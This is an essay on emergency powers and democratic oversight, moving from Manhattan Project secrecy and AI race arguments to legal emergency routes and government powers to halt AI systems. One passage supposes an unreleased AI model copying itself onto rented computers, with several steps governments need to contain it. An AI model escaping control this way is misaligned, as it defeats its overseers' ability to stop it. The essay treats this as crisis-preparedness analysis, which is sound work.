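Under the US constitution only Congress can appropriate public money, but officials at first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had voted for other things. By 1944 they needed more than they could get this way. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how officials and congressional leaders put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew its purpose. One senator got a call an hour before the secret briefing, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Officials also asked the leaders to discourage questions, and Edmondson found no sign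 in the floor debates that anyone had asked about the item.

Members of Congress who were looking for waste caused more trouble. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, who supervised part of the money, described the problem to Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). The project by then employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee on wartime waste, chaired by Harry Truman, visit Hanford. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House military spending subcommittee, had shelved a visit at Patterson's request and now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel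 eventually saw Oak Ridge, and Edmondson thinks Truman, by then president, had to approve the trip.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1,889,604,000, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, for 4 per cent. Patterson's offer to Engel suggests that Congress could have had more oversight than it got, since construction costs such as the price of a road don't reveal how a bomb works. The War Department made the offer only after a congressman threatened a public row.

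### When the rival dropped out

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work and that the warning served his aim of speeding up the American project. His guess was still reasonable, because German scientists did know about as much. But they judged that a bomb would take an immense effort that was beyond Germany's means, and they lowered its priority at about the time the Americans committed to building one. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the failure of the German programme, which never got beyond the laboratory, to mid-1942.

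By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had better sources in Germany, had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. Groves agreed in January 1944 that German use of an atomic weapon was "unlikely", but would not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. A month later Stimson told the selected congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." By June he was describing the race in the past tense. His February statement was defensible, since nobody could rule out a German bomb, but the few legislators meant to check the project on behalf of the rest heard a more alarming assessment than the one Groves had just put in writing.

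Proof that Germany had no atomic weapons came from Alsos, a mission of Allied scientists and intelligence officers who followed the invading armies to seize German laboratories, papers and researchers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote years later that the team had found "irrefutable documentary evidence" of this in Strasbourg in November 1944. According to Wellerstein, Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had captured Germany's materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. The United States first tested an atomic bomb that July.

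The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project late in 1944, the only scientist there to do so. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled his shock that March when Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was evident that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat saw no reason to stay. Some colleagues who shared his doubts wanted to find out whether the theory worked. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat was recalling these events forty years later, but the project did continue for other reasons. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of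 War Stimson*, wrote on 23 April that the bomb should help win the present war more quickly, and that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer". Germany's defeat removed the original reason for racing, but no event could remove the goal of keeping a lead.

### Two warnings from Chicago

In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, tried to reopen the question of how to use the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) accepted that fear of Germany had justified building it so fast. But they argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome its head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) They opposed early use whether or not international control was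 possible. If it was, they argued, a surprise attack on Japan would damage its prospects, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. If control was impossible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay that moment and extend its lead.

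Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world. On 16 June a panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton, reported that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Compton's first objection was serious, and Franck's committee could not show that a demonstration would end the war. But on 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished writing, the government's advisory committee on the bomb had recommended using it without warning.

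Szilard made a last attempt in July 1945 with *A Petition to the President of the United States*. He and 69 co-signers wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack "is averted" and asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it up the chain to Groves. Groves kept it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Afterwards Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard.

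In 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist worried about Germany, could reach the president through a well-connected friend, but by 1945 he had to send his concerns through General Leslie Groves, who ran the project he was questioning.

### Civilian control and permanent secrecy

Congress finally debated atomic energy openly after the war. Congress, then Truman, rejected an Army-backed bill because it would have left the Army with great influence, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Scientists from the project campaigned for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) transferred the weapons, plants and nuclear material to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. This was reform in the full sense, since Congress used its normal procedures to replace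 an improvised wartime arrangement with a permanent one that it could supervise.

The same law made wartime secrecy permanent. McMahon's first draft would have restricted technical information and left basic science free. Quist reports that legislators found it hard to separate the two, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 hardened their views. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) dates the change to April, in committee. An American plan for international control, then in circulation, relied on physical control of nuclear materials and explicitly not on secrecy.

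The Act's secrecy category, *Restricted Data*, covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless the commission judged the data safe to publish. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The commission could not exchange information on industrial uses with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Officials ordinarily have to decide to make information secret, but Quist explains that Restricted Data is "born classified", which means it is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, until an official decides otherwise. Congress kept the category, which has no expiry date, when it replaced the Act in 1954. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner's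 theory that the hidden 1944 budget item was the first American "black budget", a device that grew enormously during the Cold War.

### The race argument for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay applying the argument to AI. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Such systems could then improve AI so quickly that a lead of months might become a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take over the work in a project like the Manhattan Project. He wanted to relax controls including environmental reviews and the rules on power plants and transmission lines, because he thought they would push data centres abroad. He also wanted much more secrecy in laboratories. He argued that a larger lead would leave more room for safety, since a country two years ahead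 could use some of that time to make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, which would loosen the yearly control over spending that Engel had tried to exercise. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission gave little evidence that China's government was racing for AGI.

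In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching the *Genesis Mission*, which it called an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The comparison lent the bomb project's prestige to what is mostly a research programme, and the order bypassed very little ordinary governance. The order was public, and the department had to work within existing law and the money Congress provided.

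American officials have made larger demands in the name of winning the AI race. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies could not win a race with adversaries under a patchwork of state rules. His administration has also used energy emergency orders that help power data centres. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote in a strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI systems not doing what people intend). He created a board to waive internal requirements, including those on testing and certification, unless a statute imposed them.

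Laboratories apply the argument to their own rules. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause if its competitors continued, reasoning that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones went on. The change broke no law, but where there are few laws, voluntary commitments may be the main control, and this reasoning would excuse any company from keeping a commitment its competitors had not made.

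### Is the rival close, and does racing help?

In 1942 Compton inferred what Germany was doing from what it was able to do. People who write about China and AI often make the same inference. China's capability is easier to check than Germany's was, because Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to test. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. China's aim is less clear. Its national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, not for reaching AGI first. China could be close behind the United States in capability without trying to reach AGI first, though a government's published plans are weak evidence of what it intends in secret.

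The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with a similar problem of proof in cases about governments that keep everyone's communications data in the name of national security. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, describe rulings that require the threat to be "genuine and present or foreseeable" and supported by concrete circumstances. The rulings concern surveillance, not weapons or rival laboratories, but a similar test could be applied to the bomb. Compton's fear of a German bomb might have passed in 1942, when Germany had discovered fission and had the scientists and some of the uranium, but the test would have been much harder to pass in late 1944.

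Racing can also speed up the rival. It did not speed up Germany, partly because Szilard and other scientists began withholding papers in 1940. Quist describes one that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and spent the war short of the heavy water they used instead. This is good evidence that secrecy can slow a competitor, although the physicists arranged the secrecy themselves, after an admiral told them that they could impose whatever censorship they liked and the government would do nothing.

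The American bomb project sped up the Soviet one. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Spies at Los Alamos later supplied the design that the Soviets copied for their first bomb. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest programme into a crash one. AI companies sell access to their models, which makes it even easier for rivals to follow them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

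A small calculation shows how much depends on the rival's reaction. Say that racing lowers the chance that the rival gets there first by r, and that the rival's winning would cost W. Haste raises the chance of a disaster of one's own making by a, and that disaster would cost D. Leaving institutional harm aside, racing is worthwhile only if

r × W > a × D

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 0.1, a = 0.02, and W and D are both 1,000. The expected benefit of racing is 100 and the expected harm is 20, so racing passes the test. If the rival notices and speeds up too, r might fall to 0.01, which would cut the benefit to 10 and make racing fail. Racing also fails with the original r if D is 10,000, because the expected harm rises to 200. Someone might choose that value for D if they think a careless AI project could end in extinction but a Chinese victory could not. People who disagree about racing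 usually disagree about one of these four quantities.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by cutting safety. More teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger. So can information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to cut safety. Better intelligence therefore may not calm a race, though it might have done so in 1944 if Groves had been readier to believe it.

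Nobody offered the Soviet Union an agreement on atomic weapons before the United States used the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to approach the Soviets early, but they refused that September. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control at the United Nations, but it would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviets wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. Stalin might have refused an earlier offer too, since he already knew about the project from his spies. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the commission recommended a race. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning, whereas others want an agreement to slow AI before anyone wins.

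### If the race is lost

Defenders of racing answer that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. The United States raced against a German bomb that did not exist, which by Brookings' figures cost about a third of what it spent on tanks. If the Americans had slowed down and Germany had built the bomb first, Hitler could have had the only atomic bombs in the world, and no later inquiry or election could have undone that. Given the evidence available in 1942, this was a good argument for building the bomb quickly, and Italian and German refugees who had experienced fascism had good reason to accept it.

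The need to race is a weaker argument for bypassing the particular controls that officials avoided. Speed required factories, land and priority for materials, all of which Congress had provided for by statute. It is much less obvious that speed required misleading Engel, or keeping a petition from the president after Germany had surrendered. Someone who accepts the need to race can still ask how many months each control would add.

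Losing a race is also more final with some technologies than with others. The Soviet Union lost the race for the atomic bomb but caught up in four years. Aschenbrenner would reply that AI is different because it can speed up its own development, so the leader pulls further ahead. If he is right, losing the AI race would be worse than losing the race for the bomb was in 1945, but winning it with a system that its builders could not control would be worse too.

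Wellerstein observes that the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it "could be used to justify nearly anything." In 1944 it was largely up to Groves, who was running the American bomb project, to judge whether the race was over. He treated it as real until someone proved otherwise, and intelligence can seldom prove that a secret project does not exist. A government could limit the use of this justification by recording at the start what evidence would end the race, and by having someone outside the project make the judgment.

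## The case for emergency powers written in advance

Supporters of legal emergency routes want to set the terms of an exception before any race or crisis begins. They agree with Locke that ordinary procedure is sometimes too slow, and with Schmitt that no law can list every danger. But a law can specify who may declare an emergency, who receives which powers, how long those powers last and what nobody may do with them. Legislators can debate these rules before a crisis, when they don't yet know who will hold office during it or whom the powers will hurt.

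When a fast lawful route can prevent more of the loss, people gain less by breaking the law, but breaking it does just as much harm.

### The Roman dictatorship

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino took the Roman Republic as their model in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). When an invasion or revolt threatened Rome, the Senate could call on the consuls, the two magistrates who headed the government, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself. The dictator had sweeping military and police powers, but only for six months, and he could not use them to change the constitution. His task was to end the danger and restore the previous order.

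Each rule guarded against a different abuse. One body declared the emergency and another person acted, so nobody could gain power by announcing a crisis. The consuls lost power to the dictator, so they had a reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The fixed term meant nobody had to judge when the emergency was over, a judgment Schmitt left to the sovereign. And because the dictator could not change the constitution, he could not abolish the six-month limit.

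About ninety Roman dictators served over three hundred years, and none stayed beyond six months. The Senate controlled their funding, and they could not start offensive wars. But Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC, and the men who revived the title in the first century BC ignored the old limits. Sulla took it with no fixed term and with authority to rewrite the laws, and Julius Caesar eventually held it for life.

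The early record may be weaker evidence for written rules than their supporters hope. According to van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, informal restraints controlled the dictators, not formal legal ones. If so, a country that copies the six-month rule without the political culture around it may leave out the restraints that mattered more. Caesar's career fits this reading, since he knew the old rule and it did not stop him.

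Ferejohn and Pasquino also observed that established democracies now seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Governments instead ask the legislature to delegate extra powers to them through ordinary statutes. This keeps the constitution formally in force, but an ordinary statute need not have a fixed term or separate the person who declares the emergency from the person who uses the powers.

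### Rising majorities

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern version in 2004, with terrorism in mind. He thought it would be odd to replace an elected leader with a temporary dictator at the worst moment of a crisis. His plan leaves the leader in place but makes the legislature's consent harder to obtain each time the emergency powers are renewed.

| Stage | Who must agree | How long the powers last |
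|---|---|---|
| First response | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, two at most if it is not |
| First vote | A simple majority of the legislature | Two or three months |
| First renewal | 60 per cent | Two months |
| Second renewal | 70 per cent | Two months |
| Each later renewal | 80 per cent | Two months |

In a chamber of 100 members, 51 votes would sustain the emergency at first. After about half a year, 21 opponents could end it. Ackerman expected members who worried about civil liberties to vote yes in the first panic, when their opposition would fail anyway, and to use the credibility they gained to oppose the emergency later. Soon needing the opposition's votes would also give a president a reason to use the powers gently. Once an emergency lapsed, the majority required for a new one would fall gradually, on the same timetable, so a government could not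 escape the 80 per cent rule by declaring the same emergency again the next day.

Legislators cannot judge a renewal if the executive controls what they know. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and give the committees immediate access to all documents. The committees would brief their colleagues before each vote, in secret if necessary, and decide how much to tell the public. Under such a rule, the congressman Albert Engel could have seen the atomic bomb project's accounts without threatening an investigation.

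South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the first extension needs a majority vote and later ones need 60 per cent. Under Poland's constitution, the president can declare an emergency for up to ninety days, and the lower house can extend it only once, for sixty more. Ackerman thought this limit dangerous, because the law would end the emergency even if the danger continued, and officials would then be tempted to act illegally.

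Ackerman designed his scheme for occasional attacks that frighten a country without threatening its existence, and he allowed that a threat to survival might justify much broader powers. The scheme would be poorly suited to a permanent technological danger of Bostrom's kind, since few legislatures would produce 80 per cent majorities every two months for decades. That may be an advantage. Half a year is usually long enough to pass an ordinary statute, which needs only a simple majority, so the rising threshold would push lawmakers to address a lasting danger through reform instead of emergency law. But just over a fifth of the members could end the response to a real danger because they did not believe in it, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes.

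### The National Emergencies Act

A similar worry led to the main American emergency law, the National Emergencies Act of 1976. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee studying the effects of ending an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 discovered that four emergencies were still in force. Congress passed the Act to end them and control new ones.

The president alone declares an emergency, and the Act does not define one. The declaration activates powers that Congress has placed in other statutes but creates none itself. Under the U.S. Code, these powers take effect only when the president specifically declares an emergency. POGO, a watchdog group, counts more than 130 of them, including powers to restrict travel, control industrial production and close communications facilities.

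Under the U.S. Code, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it during the ninety days before. The president can also end it by proclamation. Congress can end it by enacting a joint resolution, but this is difficult because it normally requires the president's signature. The original Act let simple majorities in both chambers end an emergency without that signature, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Supreme Court made that impossible in 1983, in a case that wasn't about emergency powers.

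Immigration officials suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives used a power in the immigration statute to overrule them. The Supreme Court struck down that power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), the Court reasoned that a vote that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and present it to the president. Hundreds of statutes contained such "legislative vetoes", often because Congress had given the executive more power on the condition that it could overturn particular decisions. Courts generally struck out the veto and left the executive's added power in place. In 1985, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the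 president can veto.

Congress now needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can keep the emergency in force. In 2019, Trump vetoed two resolutions that would have ended the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and Congress failed to override either veto. Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency would need the support of 80 senators to continue after six months.

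The Act sets a fast timetable, giving a committee 15 days to report a resolution and the chamber three more to vote on it. It also directs each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Congress has treated these meetings as optional. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice around 1980, and finds no later public record of such a review until a resolution in the 2005–06 Congress. By February 2025 members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, and President Biden signed it although he opposed it.

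Under present law, a national emergency continues if Congress does nothing. Some members of Congress want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a Senate bill under which an emergency would expire after 30 days without that approval. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also requires congressional approval and would restrict new declarations when Congress has not given it. The default matters because more than half of the 91 emergencies declared since 1976 were still in effect in February 2026.

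### Emergency use of medicines

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act can activate powers over almost any subject. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is much narrower, and it is the most developed emergency route for a risky technology. It lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a medicine, vaccine or medical device before full approval. Congress gave the section its main form in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001 raised fears of biological attack.

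The route begins with a finding about the danger. The secretary of defense, homeland security or health must determine that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one, or homeland security must identify a threat serious enough to affect national security. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency use. After that, the FDA must find that each product meets four conditions:

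1. The disease or condition is serious or life-threatening.
2. On all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
3. Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

Full approval of a new drug requires proof of safety and "substantial evidence" that it works, normally from well-controlled clinical trials. "May be effective" is a much lower standard, which the FDA can apply while trials are still running. In exchange, Congress required the FDA to ensure, as far as practicable, that recipients know the product's main risks and know that they can refuse it. The FDA must also have side effects monitored, and it can revoke the authorisation if new evidence weighs against the product.

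Parts of this resemble the Roman scheme. The health secretary declares the emergency, and an agency with its own scientists then judges the product, though that agency is part of the secretary's department. The authorisation doesn't change the ordinary standard, which the manufacturer must still meet to keep selling the product after the emergency. The time limit is weaker than the Roman one. A declaration originally lapsed after a year unless the secretary renewed it, but Congress removed that limit in 2013, and a declaration now generally lasts until the secretary ends it.

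The route was first used in 2005, after a defeat in court. The US military had begun compulsory vaccination against anthrax in 1998. Six people covered by the programme sued, arguing that the FDA had never properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax, the form they would face in an attack. If they were right, the military needed their informed consent or a waiver from the president. Judge Emmet Sullivan halted the programme in December 2003. The FDA issued a ruling in favour of the vaccine eight days later, and Sullivan lifted most of his order. In October 2004 he threw out the FDA's ruling because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and halted compulsory vaccination again.

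That December the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, determined that there was significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax. The health secretary made the necessary declaration in January 2005, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 January, three months after Sullivan's second order. Troops could refuse it without punishment. In December 2005, after taking public comments, the FDA issued a new ruling that the vaccine's ordinary licence covered inhaled anthrax. The emergency authorisation lapsed the following month, and the Pentagon later made vaccination compulsory again for some troops.

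No anthrax attack was under way in 2005, and the Defense Department, which wanted to vaccinate its troops, had itself found the potential emergency, so the government was plainly using the new route to get around a court. Yet under that route troops could still refuse the vaccine, a right the plaintiffs had gone to court to protect, and the FDA finished the ordinary procedure within a year. An official acting outside the law would not have had to allow refusals or finish the procedure. The FDA has since used section 564 on a far larger scale, for Covid-19 vaccines and tests.

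### Who could halt an AI system

Nobody may sell a new medicine without approval, and emergency authorisation relaxes that ban. Most countries have no such ban on advanced AI, so an emergency procedure for AI would usually have to stop something otherwise lawful, and officials would need a power to order the stop.

The European Union has come closest to writing such powers in advance. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. These powers began to apply in August 2026. They cover models on the European market, but the Act largely exempts earlier research and development, so it would be a poor tool for halting a dangerous training run.

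American state AI laws focus on disclosure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the laws of California and New York. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California requires the report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports a general power to order a shutdown. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to intervene.

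At the federal level, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model bill in 2024 that would give a new agency emergency powers to halt the development of frontier AI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. Officials have meanwhile used older laws, such as the export controls behind the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models. The main emergency law on economic sanctions requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it would be poorly suited to a danger from an American company's own model.

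Britain has a general law that might work, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, so in principle ministers could use them to close a data centre. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act. These limits are tighter than those in the American Act, although Parliament did not write them with AI in mind.

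China has the most elaborate emergency system of the countries considered here, but much of the part that covers AI is still guidance. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues report that the national plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A technical committee then issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Public-facing AI services must also register and pass a security assessment before release.

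The study lists suspending access to a critically dangerous model as a measure developers could adopt during the response phase, not as an existing statutory power. It recommends that regulators make companies commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Chinese regulators have acted quickly without such a scheme. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned enterprises over data security concerns.

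### The power to order and the ability to act

A legal power to halt a model is of little use to a government that cannot find where the model is running. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities that governments might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. They then collected nearly thirty scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. They chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood because experts disagree widely about what is likely.

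For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability applied, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any of them.

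Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Someone has to detect and identify the copy, and an agency has to take charge with the authority to make the computing provider cut off access. If other copies are running abroad, foreign governments have to do the same. One missing step can leave the model running. In the biological scenarios, fewer capabilities were irreplaceable, and governments could rely more on institutions they already had.

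If a response needs 12 capabilities and a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it has only about a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready.

Mengesha and colleagues call their numbers illustrative, and their definitions raise the count of necessary capabilities by including those that other essential measures depend on. Still, it is worrying that they judged a government would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance rather than improvise them. Their first recommendations, which would cost little, are to name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, computing providers and allied regulators. The method does not settle what should trigger a response, so legislators would still have to define the triggers.

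### Emergency stops in blockchain protocols

Blockchain developers have had to make similar choices. Their protocols hold people's money under rules that are supposed to run automatically, but many include an emergency stop in case a thief finds a flaw. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies these stops by scope and by who can trigger them. A narrow stop freezes one account, and the broadest halts a whole network. Stops may be triggered by a few people with digital keys, an appointed committee or a community vote.

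They express the expected cost of a design, m, as

cost(m) = C(m) + Σ P(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)]

C is the trust the community loses by letting someone override the rules, even if nobody ever uses the stop. P is the probability of an incident of type h. T is the time the design takes to contain an incident, D is the damage per unit of time, and B is the disruption to everyone else. A faster trigger reduces T but tends to raise C, because fewer people control the trigger.

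In 52 verified cases, keyholders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes and committees in 60 to 90 minutes, while community votes took days or weeks. But keyholders contained only 38 per cent of their incidents, compared with 54 per cent for committees. The samples are small and the groups faced different kinds of incident, so the difference doesn't show that committees are better. Narrow stops did no worse than broad ones, which gives some support for limiting the scope of emergency powers.

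The designers of the Balancer protocol gave each pool of funds a fixed period in which the team could pause it. During a theft in November 2025, the team could do nothing for pools whose period had ended, and the theft succeeded. The team paused newer pools, where the period was still running, and contained the loss. Balancer had let the emergency power itself expire, whereas in Rome only each dictator's use of it expired. A legislature can avoid Balancer's problem by keeping the power in statute permanently and putting a short limit on every use.

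### Does a ready-made power invite use?

Ackerman himself raised the main objection to writing emergency powers in advance. He warned that once the powers exist, officials will be tempted to use them for moderate crises, and the public will get used to hearing the word "emergency". The American record supports this. Presidents have made dozens of declarations under a law that Congress passed to restrain them, and the first emergency authorisation of a medicine was a more direct response to a lawsuit than to an attack.

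Supporters of writing emergency powers in advance argue that without them, officials stretch existing law or act first and find the authority later, as the Army did when it backdated General Groves's written powers by 19 months. Courts often allow this during a crisis. Ackerman's example was the Supreme Court's 1944 decision upholding the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Judges and scholars spent decades regretting it, but Ackerman thought such slow correction could work only if serious emergencies came once or twice in a lifetime.

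Lawmakers may also prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. This is good evidence against detailed plans for a single scenario, but weaker evidence against rules about who decides and for how long, because those rules do not depend on how a virus spreads.

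The objection and the reply are both right about some laws, because officials can choose which law to use. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act was available when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but ministers used a public health law from 1984 and a new statute instead. Under the 1984 law, urgent regulations could stay in force for 28 days without Parliament's approval, compared with seven days under the Civil Contingencies Act. A strict emergency law will do little to restrain a government that can reach the same result through a looser one, so legislators who write a strict law also have to narrow the looser one.

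## The case for keeping ordinary institutions in charge

Defenders of ordinary institutions accept that some dangers leave little time, but deny that this is a reason to bypass legislatures, courts and the public. People in a hurry make more mistakes, and mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high, so an urgent danger makes it more important that someone can question the plan. Defenders would rather prepare citizens and everyday procedures so that officials seldom need special powers, while supporters of emergency powers written in advance want those powers ready for officials to use.

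### Thinking before the emergency

In a 2002 essay, the American scholar Elaine Scarry examined what she called "the argument from speed". For fifty years, American leaders had argued that a president could not wait for Congress because nuclear missiles could arrive within minutes. Presidents then stopped asking for declarations of war even in slower conflicts such as Korea and Vietnam. Scarry compared this reasoning with what happened on 11 September 2001.

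American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon on the morning of September 11, 2001. By Scarry's timeline, the plane lost radio contact 55 minutes before the crash, and a passenger phoned the Justice Department to report the hijacking 20 minutes before the crash. No fighter reached the plane in time. On United Flight 93, passengers took about 23 minutes to learn of the attacks on the World Trade Center, check the news with several people on the ground, discuss a plan and vote on it. They then attacked the hijackers, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania without reaching its target.

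The 9/11 Commission later weakened part of this comparison. It put the Pentagon crash eight minutes earlier than Scarry had, and found that aviation officials did not tell the military Flight 77 was missing until minutes before the crash, so the military never had 55 minutes. But officials lost the time while passing information between agencies, which fits Scarry's explanation. The passengers on Flight 93 could see the threat and had many independent sources of news. They were also risking their own lives, whereas a pilot who shot down an airliner would have been deciding for everyone on board.

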